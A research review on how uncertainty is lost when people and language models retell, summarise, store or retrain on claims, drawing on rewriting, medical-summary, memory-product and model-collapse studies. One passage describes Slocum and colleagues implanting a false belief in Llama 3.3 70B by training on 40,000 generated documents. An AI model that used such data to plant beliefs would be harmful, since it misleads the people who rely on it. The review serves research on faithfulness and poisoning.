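Nearly all the retellings included the direction of the forecast, but only 30–45% included anything about its reliability. Length did not help, because people who spoke for longer mostly added more of the forecaster's arguments. Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling. Those who heard originals rated the reliable versions 1.18 standard deviations more reliable than the doubtful ones. Among those who heard retellings, the difference was only 0.12, a loss of 90%. The difference in the perceived direction of the forecast shrank by about 35%.

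This loss made doubtful forecasts seem more reliable after retelling and reliable ones less so, while average perceived reliability stayed the same. A guess passed on this way seems more certain than it should, and a well-supported claim loses some of the credit it deserves.

When asked, the speakers could accurately report how reliable the forecasts were, and they thought this was as important to pass on as the forecasts themselves. But it apparently did not come to mind while they were talking. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder to mention both on the recording screen, the difference between the two losses disappeared. People seldom get such a reminder in everyday conversation. In a large collection of recorded British speech, people asking for information almost never asked how reliable it was.

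Graeber's experiment covers a single retelling. Psychologists have studied longer chains since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932, but mostly to see which facts survive. Bartlett found that people invent causes for parts of a story that they can't make sense of. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, passed short stories through chains of three people, in a project with 2,389 participants. Each story had seven possible endings, from predictable to very surprising. Retellings stayed about as surprising as the originals, even when people had dropped or changed the event that caused the surprise. An impression can evidently survive without the words that created it, so doubt might survive when someone drops a "maybe". But Breithaupt and colleagues didn't measure certainty, and their stories described events rather than claims for which someone had weighed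 the evidence.

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) used more relevant material in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, where crowd workers repeatedly shortened summaries of medical papers. Research still lacks a chain experiment in which people do the same rewriting task one after another while researchers track the certainty expressed at each step. Belem and colleagues propose one that would tell some people to preserve only the meaning and others to preserve the certainty as well.

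## Experiments on how language models change the certainty of a text

Language models are easier to test than people because a researcher can give the same sentence to several models, have them rewrite it repeatedly, and compare every version with the original. Belem and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They asked models to paraphrase or simplify sentences, which should not change the meaning, and measured how often the new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the old one. This tests the third step in how a guess comes to look like fact, where a model writes an answer from text it has been given.

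### Measuring certainty distortion

Suppose c(x) is a number between 0 and 1 for how sure a text x sounds. If x_o is the original and x_M is the model's version, the change in certainty is

δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

A positive δ means that the model's version sounds surer. Certainty distortion, or CD, is the share of texts for which δ is not zero:

CD = (number of texts with δ ≠ 0) / (number of texts)

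If a model makes 30 of 100 sentences more certain and 15 less certain, CD is 45% and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. The measure counts how many texts changed, not how much each one changed.

Nobody can read c(x) directly off a page, so Belem and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts:

1. The judge receives the texts as A and B, with nothing to show which is the original.
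2. It writes out the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B".
3. The researchers repeat the comparison with the order reversed.
4. If both verdicts favour the same text, the milder one counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts on 240 pairs of texts with those of the 129 human raters mentioned earlier. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.47 against the raters' average verdict, while a typical rater scored 0.34 against the average of the others. The judge therefore matches the general opinion better than a typical person does, but people disagree so much about certainty that this is not a demanding standard.

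A second check used sentences that the researchers had made more or less certain. An earlier version of the judge, which had three possible verdicts, detected 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It also found a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, so some of the distortion reported below is probably the judge's error.

### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

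The models either paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also either paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital or put them into plain language for a patient. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain, so those results don't describe ordinary reports.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Inflation to deflation: science | Inflation to deflation: X-ray |
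| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In a typical case, Gemini paraphrased a paper's suggestion that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest when the event is first experienced, and changed "may be" to "is". Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on science, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray reports. The X-ray result may come from the judge, because when the researchers re-scored the outputs with an older trained classifier, Llama's X-ray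 paraphrases became more certain in 11.8% of cases and less certain in only 1.2%.

A model can't make a flat statement much more certain or a heavily hedged one much less certain, so Belem and colleagues ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sentences, while models lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most certain ones. Models are therefore more likely to make a guess more certain than to make a well-supported claim less certain.

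The 75% figure includes every change the judge could detect, however slight. When the researchers counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the distortion rate in news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. So most of the changes were slight and may make no difference to a reader.

X-ray sentences changed less than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many general scientific claims and revert to familiar phrasing, which they can't do for an observation about one patient. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which encourages models to replace words such as "may" and "suggests". The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such instruction, and the plain-language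 prompt included one to preserve all clinical information.

### Comparison with journalists and with larger models

Every model's rate for news rewriting was well above the 23.9% that the same judge found in human-written news, which suggests that models do more than reproduce the habits of science journalism. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists worked from whole papers and interviews, for editors with their own aims, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

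Larger models did not consistently do better. In news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 69.5% for the newer and larger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was slightly worse than its smallest version, though the direction of its errors had changed. It made only 15.1% of the sentences surer, so it must have made about 31% less sure. On X-ray paraphrases, larger models did not steadily improve in any direction. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and a newer one could behave like either GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

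Single sentences also contain little that a model could leave out. For a more realistic test, Belem and colleagues had the five smaller models paraphrase or summarise 500 academic abstracts, then matched each claim in the output to its counterpart in the original. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not checked this version of the judge against people, so these ratios are less reliable than the ones for single sentences.

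### Hedges on medical diagnoses

A document can contain dozens of claims, each with its own hedge. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed these individually through 1,200 hospital notes and pathology reports. They paired each medical condition with the words that qualify it, such as "possible" with "pneumonia", and sorted the resulting 9,184 pairs into five levels:

1. Certainly absent: "no evidence of"
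2. Probably present: "likely"
3. Possibly present: "cannot exclude"
4. Undetermined: "unclear"
5. Not asserted, only something to check: "rule out"

A rule-based program found the pairs, so that no language model would help create its own test. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the pairs and, on average, judged 82% correct.

GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a short summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Depending on the model and the task, 33–55% of the conditions still appeared in the new text. Of these, 34–46% kept their original level of uncertainty, while 38–45% lost their qualifying words and were stated as definite. The models added doubt to only 1–2%.

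This is far more lopsided than the results for single sentences, and some of the gap probably comes from the method. More than a third of the pairs are definite negatives such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt, so the percentages don't measure only how often hedges were lost. The count could also miss hedges that a model expressed in unusual words. For example, a program that looks for standard clinical phrases might not recognize "Your doctors aren't sure yet" as a rewording of "indeterminate". This would affect the patients' versions most, which did have the worst scores.

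Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem. Du and colleagues also ran BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. All the outputs scored around 82%, because a sentence about pneumonia is very similar to one about possible pneumonia.

### Broader claims with the hedges still in place

A summary can overstate its source without losing a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at how widely a claim applies. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

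- described a whole category instead of the people studied, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense for a result that the researchers had observed in one sample
- recommended an action

One paper reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on certain treatments. In its summary of the paper, Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

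Across 4,900 summaries by ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had the worst results. Depending on the instructions, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in their summaries than in the original abstracts. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also had several models summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions.

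The broadened claims often contained "may" or "suggests", so a count of hedges would not have found them. Claude models did best on this test, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of about three quarters of the findings it rewrote as news. The two results come from different versions of Claude, but a model that preserves the scope of a claim can evidently still change its certainty.

A model could do the same to a forum post. If an owner writes "my battery drains faster since the update", a model could answer that "the update may drain the battery". This answer adds a hedge but still extends one person's experience to every phone.

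### Spoken hedges, chat and forum posts

Scientific papers and medical reports use formal hedges, but people on forums mostly write "maybe", "I think" and "not sure, but". The closest evidence on such wording comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. The researchers shortened transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos in three ways. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "might" and "I feel that", but not formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases".

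When a model summarised the transcripts, conversational hedges fell from roughly 5% of the words to 0.9%. They also fell when a retrieval system merely selected passages. A third method, in which a model picked out medical sentences and kept their wording, had no significant effect on either group. The retrieval result suggests that AI search can lose casual doubt before a model starts to write its answer.

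Some of the lost words were probably fillers, since the conversational list includes a Japanese expression meaning "kind of", which speakers can use without doubting anything. Words that express certainty also became rarer in the summaries, which moved towards the neutral tone of a textbook. That tone seems to have misled the model that read them. It mistook one of 64 false or misleading videos for a sound one when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. The researchers don't attribute these errors to certainty alone, since the summaries had also lost emotional and social language and gained technical terms.

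In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested memory products, which extract "facts" from a user's conversations and store them for later sessions. Kwon gave two of them, mem0 and LangMem, five wordings of a casual, second-hand remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products stored all five as flat statements. A simple store that saved each message word for word kept the tentative phrasing. When Kwon varied the model that mem0 used for extraction, all four models removed the doubt from at least four of the five wordings.

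This can cause trouble even when nobody lies. In another test, Alice's role was correct when someone mentioned it but later changed in a conversation that the system never saw. Both products kept the old role as a current fact in all four conversations. The March guess about the battery could become outdated in the same way.

Kwon then gave five models a stored note about Alice's role and had them decide on her requests for access. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted access based on it, and the other three did so less often than when the note stated her role as fact. When it said she was "reportedly" an administrator, four of the five granted access exactly as often as when it stated her role as fact. A model that reads an answer beginning "some users report" may therefore treat the claim almost as fact. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately,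 did discount "reportedly", so stronger models may be more careful. All of these scenarios are small and artificial, and they show what can happen but not how often.

None of these experiments tracks whether a hedge in a forum post survives in a model's answer, and none tests how a model combines several documents that differ in certainty. The closest is Goyal and colleagues' comparison of Reddit Answers with its sources, which found slightly more hedging in the answers than in the comments. Applying the laboratory results to forums is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, because informal doubt disappeared in both the transcripts and the memory products. But a model that draws on twenty comments may add hedges, such as "experiences vary", that it has no reason to add when it rewrites one sentence.

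### What happens when models rewrite their own output

In a closed loop, a claim goes through more than one rewrite. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

In the scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first of the five rewrites. In the X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them surer after one round and 40% after five, while deflation stayed roughly level for all the models. In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", with each version only a little surer than the one before. Sentences that had become surer than the original rarely went back, because a model given only the latest version cannot see that an earlier one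 was hedged.

One possible reason for the difference is that the X-ray reports had more hedges to lose (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings). A forum guess like "Not sure, but I think the update drains the battery" is closer to the X-ray reports, with two hedges in ten words. Its certainty might also rise over several rounds, but this is a guess based on one difference between two datasets.

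*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains but didn't measure certainty. Small open models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver being fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a passing car, and ended with a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an accident with a rock. One model lost facts more than five times as fast through Thai as through French. Every version of the lorry story printed in the paper is a flat statement, so a reader couldn't have told from the tone which one was accurate.

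For a way to describe where such chains end up, the most useful source is Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They ran chains of 50 steps and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1, differences between the starting texts remain at the end, and if it is 0, every chain ends at the same value I. Researchers who study cultural change call such an end point an attractor. Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors when the instructions were looser, for example when a model had to continue a text or take inspiration from it instead of rephrasing it.

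If certainty has an attractor, a level that texts drift toward as they are repeatedly rewritten, a hedged guess and a well-supported fact would end up sounding equally sure. Something similar happened in the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, where doubtful and reliable forecasts became hard to tell apart after one retelling. The five-round chains are too short to show whether such an attractor exists, but they suggest that the task affects how certainty changes. Answering a question from web pages gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing does.

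### Possible causes

Shortening is the simplest explanation for the added certainty, but heavy cutting can't be the whole cause. A hedge takes up space, and the claim makes sense without it. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty. But when they looked only at outputs within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45–55% of their news versions. Small cuts could still play a part, because a model can delete a "may" and stay within that limit. In Du and colleagues' study of hospital notes, short summaries for clinicians kept more hedges than plain-language versions, where the instruction was to simplify and not to condense.

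Genre conventions explain more of the change in certainty. Claude and Gemini often opened their news versions with phrases such as "researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano tended to keep the paper's "we find" and changed certainty least. The results for hospital notes also fit this explanation, since clinicians expect hedged language and patients' leaflets seldom use it. Genre can't be the only cause, because certainty also changed in plain paraphrases, where the models had no new style to imitate.

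Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they would themselves endorse, which would be partly defensible because the extra certainty would reflect other evidence from their training. They asked the models whether they supported each scientific claim and how strongly. The answers had almost no relation to the changes in certainty (Kendall's tau was about −0.1), so the added certainty doesn't appear to come from anything the models had learned about the claims.

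Gemini 2.5 Flash was much better at identifying the level of doubt in a phrase than at keeping it in a rewrite, so the problem is not mainly a failure to identify what hedges mean. When asked to sort 500 phrases into the five clinical levels, it got 78.4% right. It was weakest on "possible", which it had to separate from "probable" and "unclear".

The remaining possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Other studies have found that this training discourages models from expressing uncertainty when they answer questions, but those studies did not cover rewriting. A direct test would give the same sentences to a model before and after preference training, and Belem and colleagues leave that to future work.

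### What instructions can and cannot repair

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce the distortion by adding three sentences to their prompts, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to invent anything, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. Average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions. The instruction about certainty also brought inflation and deflation roughly into balance.

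Balance is a limited improvement because about 40% of the rewrites still differed in certainty from their originals. Errors in opposite directions cancel out only in an average, so someone who reads an answer that overstates the certainty of a claim about a phone update isn't helped by an answer that understates it on another topic.

Du and colleagues had similar results when they told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of surviving conditions with the right level of doubt rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 62.5% at best, and at least 23% were still stated as definite. Kwon's instruction to keep the speaker's doubt when storing a remark worked better, though on a narrower problem. It cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, and confident statements stayed confident.

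Vaguer instructions can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion rose by 90% compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude was the exception. An instruction seems to need to name what the model should preserve, and a user who asks only for an accurate answer has not mentioned certainty.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, has no consistent effect either. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and lower settings slowed the loss of facts in Mohamed and colleagues' chains. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, the same change increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, mostly towards greater certainty. A company that lowered the temperature to preserve facts could end up with answers that sound more certain.

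Storing the original words prevents rewriting from changing how certain they sound, but the model that reads them can still overlook the uncertainty. When Kwon's store returned the exact words of a casual remark that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated her role as unconfirmed, but the other four models granted her requests as if the role were established.

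## What happens to guesses when models train on recycled text

When a model rewrites a forum post, the post is in its input, and anyone can compare the two versions. That comparison isn't available when a model has learned from the post in training, because it later answers without the original in its input. If someone publishes that answer, the next model may train on it. Research on this recycling mostly measures accuracy and variety, not hedges, but it shows which texts tend to disappear from a corpus and how fast.

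### How repeated copying loses rare texts

The standard account of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. In early collapse, models lose rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Three kinds of error build up from one generation to the next:

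- **Sampling error:** each generation learns from a limited number of texts, so a rare case may be missing by chance.
- **Limited capacity:** a model may be too simple for the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, for example, has its own peak somewhere between them, where there may be no data at all.
- **Learning error:** the training procedure may miss the best available fit, even with unlimited data.

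Sampling error alone can cause collapse. Suppose that 99 of 100 texts about a phone's battery trouble blame an update and one blames a faulty charger. If the next corpus consists of 100 random copies of these texts, the chance that none of them mentions the charger is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Once the charger explanation is lost, it can't come back unless somebody outside the loop writes about it again, even if it was correct.

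Numbers lose their variety too. Shumailov and colleagues analysed a chain in which each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of values, then draws the next generation's values from that curve. The spread shrinks to zero. The centre also drifts away from the original average, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critical review of research on collapse. If phone owners' guesses at the lost battery life ranged from 5% to 40%, a chain like this could end with the same wrong figure in every text. The agreement would make the figure look well established, even though nobody had deleted a hedge.

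Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it further on a standard set of texts, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the results, the models' error on real text rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. When each round included a random 10% of the original texts, performance fell only slightly.

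### What changes when the old texts stay

In most of these experiments, each model's output replaces the previous corpus. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic because old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. In some sequences, each new model learned only from the previous model's stories, while in others it learned from the original stories plus everything earlier models had written. In the first group, error on test stories rose, and one third-generation story has a mother explaining that "if you're not sure, the lumber is special". In the second group, error stayed level or fell.

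They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

- replacing the data: E × n
- accumulating the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.645 × E

After ten rounds, the error is 10E if each new batch replaces the old data and about 1.55E if the batches accumulate. Accumulation keeps the error lower because the tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the data, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as it would alone.

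The protection comes from keeping the original texts, not from having more text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with a larger batch each time, the models still got worse, only more slowly. Even when they added new data to the old, the error of models that generate faces kept rising slowly.

In this research, "real" data means data that the models in the loop did not generate, whether or not it is accurate. The children's stories count as real even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, and so does a mistaken forum post. Keeping the original texts would therefore keep the March guess about the battery, with its hedge, even if the guess was wrong.

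Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, loss of rare data, and the appearance of things that were not in the original data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

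Schaeffer, who co-wrote both papers, and colleagues expect that average error will not grow catastrophically, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. But they expect some rare data to disappear, and think it's unclear how much or how quickly. The results on accumulation don't answer that question because they are about average error, and a model can do well on average while losing nearly everything about an obscure phone.

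### Where the debate stands in 2026

Models have kept improving rapidly while generated text has spread across the web, so the catastrophic version of the prediction looks wrong so far. The remaining dispute is about slower losses and how much fresh human writing it takes to prevent them.

Developers can't reliably separate human text from generated text, though many earlier proofs assumed they could. Turgeman and Tirer dropped this assumption in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). In their set-up, a model repeatedly fits a bell curve to a growing pool of unlabelled values, some real and some generated. They proved that the fitted curve eventually matches the real one if every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. The curves can still match if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

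The fit can take a very long time to improve. It improves at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly if the share is higher. By their equations, if batches are equal in size and 99% generated, removing a tenth of the first model's error in the average would take tens of thousands of rounds. No company will train that many generations of models, so the share of human text still matters in practice.

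Two surveys are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% can halt a model's progress. This doesn't necessarily contradict Turgeman and Tirer. The proof concerns whether more data keep improving a model when a fixed share is flawed, while Turgeman and Tirer study generated data that improve with the model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also emphasizes where generated data come from. In its networks of models that learn from each other, a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, as long as the other model receives information only from stable sources.

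The most useful measurements for rare material come from Le's *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026). Le trained chains of very simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. He also ran OPT-125m on the same kind of text that Shumailov and colleagues used, restarting from the original pretrained model in every generation. The table shows how many of the rarer words in the first corpus were still in the last one.

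| New corpus in each generation | Simple model on Darwin, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only generated text | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 89% |

For the simple models, random sampling predicted these losses almost exactly. When OPT-125m was trained only on its own output, it kept far more of the rare words than sampling predicted, probably because each generation started again from a model that had already learned them from other text.

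Some filters made the loss of rare words much worse. When Le kept only the generated text that best matched a reference portion of Darwin's book, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when he kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56%. Developers also filter their training data, though with different methods. A filter that favours polished, typical prose might remove a post that begins "not sure, but I think" and keep a version that states the same guess as fact, but Le did not test this.

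Le also considers facts that change. Suppose that in each round fresh text supplies a fact with probability φ, copying preserves it with probability σ, and the fact changes with probability r. The share of facts that the models have right then settles at

φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − r))

If φ is 0.3 and r is 0.1, perfect copying (σ = 1) leaves 81% of facts right and 19% outdated. With σ = 0.8, about 60% are right and 8% are outdated. More faithful copying preserves more true facts but also more outdated ones, including outdated guesses with their hedges intact. Le confirmed the general pattern by training OPT-125m on 2,000 invented facts, and the model gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster.

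### An illustration with ten texts

Recycling can remove rare words from a corpus, but no plausible amount of it will remove hedges like "maybe" and "I think", which are among the most common expressions in English. It can, however, separate a hedge from the particular claim it qualified. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this might happen.

Suppose the claim that the update drains the battery appears in ten texts and is hedged in two of them. If the next corpus is ten copies drawn at random from these texts, the chance that it contains no hedged text is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the copying continues, all ten texts will eventually be of one kind, because a kind that has disappeared can't be copied again. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the chance that all the texts end up being of one kind equals that kind's share at the start, so they end up all hedged with probability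 0.2 and all unhedged with probability 0.8.

Sampling alone does not favour certainty. If eight of the ten texts had hedged at the start, all ten would probably have ended up hedged. Over many claims like this one, the average share of hedged texts stays at 20%, but each chain ends at 0% or 100%, so the average does not describe any single chain. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes a similar point about training, where developers typically care about the result of one run and can't afford to average over many.

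The number of texts determines how long this takes. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For the whole public web, that is trillions of rounds, so they consider total collapse no practical threat. For the ten texts, it is roughly ten. This kind of accident can therefore happen to a guess about an obscure phone, while a popular claim with a million texts behind it is safe.

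Now suppose that copying is biased. Each copy drops a hedge with probability u and adds one to an unhedged text with probability v. If h is the share of hedged texts, the expected share in the next round is

h_next = (1 − u) × h + v × (1 − h)

The share stops changing when the hedges lost, u × h, equal the hedges gained, v × (1 − h). This happens at h = v / (u + v). With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the share settles at one third. A set of texts that all hedge at first would be 80% hedged after one round and about 45% hedged after five:

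1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7^5 ≈ 0.45

The share of hedged statements would eventually settle at one third whatever the starting share, even if no statements were hedged at first. If copies never added hedges, the share would fall to 33% after five rounds and eventually to zero.

The values of u and v are made up, and rewriting experiments don't provide realistic ones. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but their rates depended heavily on the task and the type of text. In Du and colleagues' hospital notes, models dropped far more qualifying words than they added, and a process with that imbalance would settle well below one third.

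Keeping old texts slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. The table compares three ways of building each new corpus. All three start with a corpus in which every text hedges, and they use the same u and v.

| New corpus | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest copies only | 80% | 45% | 33% |
| All earlier texts plus an equal batch of new copies each round | 90% | 75% | 33% |
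| 70% copies, 30% new posts that all hedge | 86% | 73% | 73% |

In the second case, the share would take more than 450 rounds to fall to 45%, so for practical purposes accumulation works well. Fresh posts help permanently, but they don't restore the share to its original 100%. Turgeman and Tirer's guarantee covers copying that is right on average, so it doesn't apply to copying that tends to drop hedges. The fresh posts must also still contain hedges, which requires people who are still unsure and say so.

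The fixed level is an attractor, like those in Perez and colleagues' rewriting chains. One explanation comes from research on how languages change. When each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what learners are inclined to produce anyway. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied this idea to two 7-billion-parameter language models over ten generations of training on generated text. They predicted that pragmatic constructions, which depend on the speaker's purpose and situation, would disappear before purely grammatical ones, and report that the experiments confirmed this. Hedges are mostly pragmatic, so they could disappear early too, but Guo and colleagues counted types of sentence structure, not hedges.

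The arithmetic would be the same if people copied answers from a model that never changed. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates this social loop from the technical one and argues that the social one can have consequences without any retraining.

### Whether a model learns the qualifier with the claim

A model doesn't store texts and repeat them, so the ten-text example simplifies training by treating it as copying. A model might learn from "not sure, but I think the update drains the battery" that the update drains the battery, that some people suspect it does, or almost nothing. Experiments on this question usually train a model on statements that carry some sign of how reliable they are, then check whether it answers as though the statements were true.

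Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as the signs, so that the model could not know their meaning in advance. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model learned made-up names for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, from definitions that began with one of two tags. It also saw questions and answers about these people. The answers always agreed with definitions carrying the first tag and never with those carrying the second.
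2. The model then saw new definitions with both tags, but no questions or answers about the new names.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better when the definition carried the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage which kind of statement to rely on, and this changed what it learned in the second. The effect was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared when the definitions were written more like ordinary prose, with the tag followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

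Phrases like "not sure, but" could work as natural tags if the claims that follow them conflict with other texts more often than unhedged claims do. A model would then learn less from hedged guesses, roughly as a careful reader would want. But people on forums also hedge many true claims, sometimes only to be polite. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were perfectly predictive, and the effect shrank when the researchers made them less so.

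A footnote in the same paper describes a test that skipped the first stage and used the real words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better, judging by its answers when asked directly who a made-up name referred to. But even an outright denial made no clear difference when the questions were about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. The model may have missed the "not", or it may have learned too little from either kind of statement for a difference to show.

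Larger and more realistic tests are less encouraging. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the correct figure is 350°F. The trained models used such claims in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and often defended them in debates with another model. Making the documents look more or less credible had little effect on how firmly the models adopted the claims.

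A warning after training also had little effect. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, its answers agreed with the false claim only slightly less often. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were more fragile. The battery guess would be easier to instill, since it is plausible and nothing written before the update contradicts it. But a guess on a forum starts as one post, not 40,000 documents, so it would probably need to be repeated many times to have a similar effect.

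Krasheninnikov paired tags with examples showing which documents deserved trust. Slocum's documents had signs of credibility but no such examples, which may explain the different results. Ordinary training may also lack clear examples of this kind. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that developers train models on mixed documents without information about where each one came from, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A confident, well-written post could then influence a model more than a hesitant one from someone who owns the phone.

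Developers could label training documents with their sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web address to the start of its text, which helps a model group documents by source and distinguish, for example, a meme about Apple's Tim Cook from a biography. This might help a model separate forum posts from manufacturers' notices, but it would not separate a hedged post from an unhedged one in the same thread.

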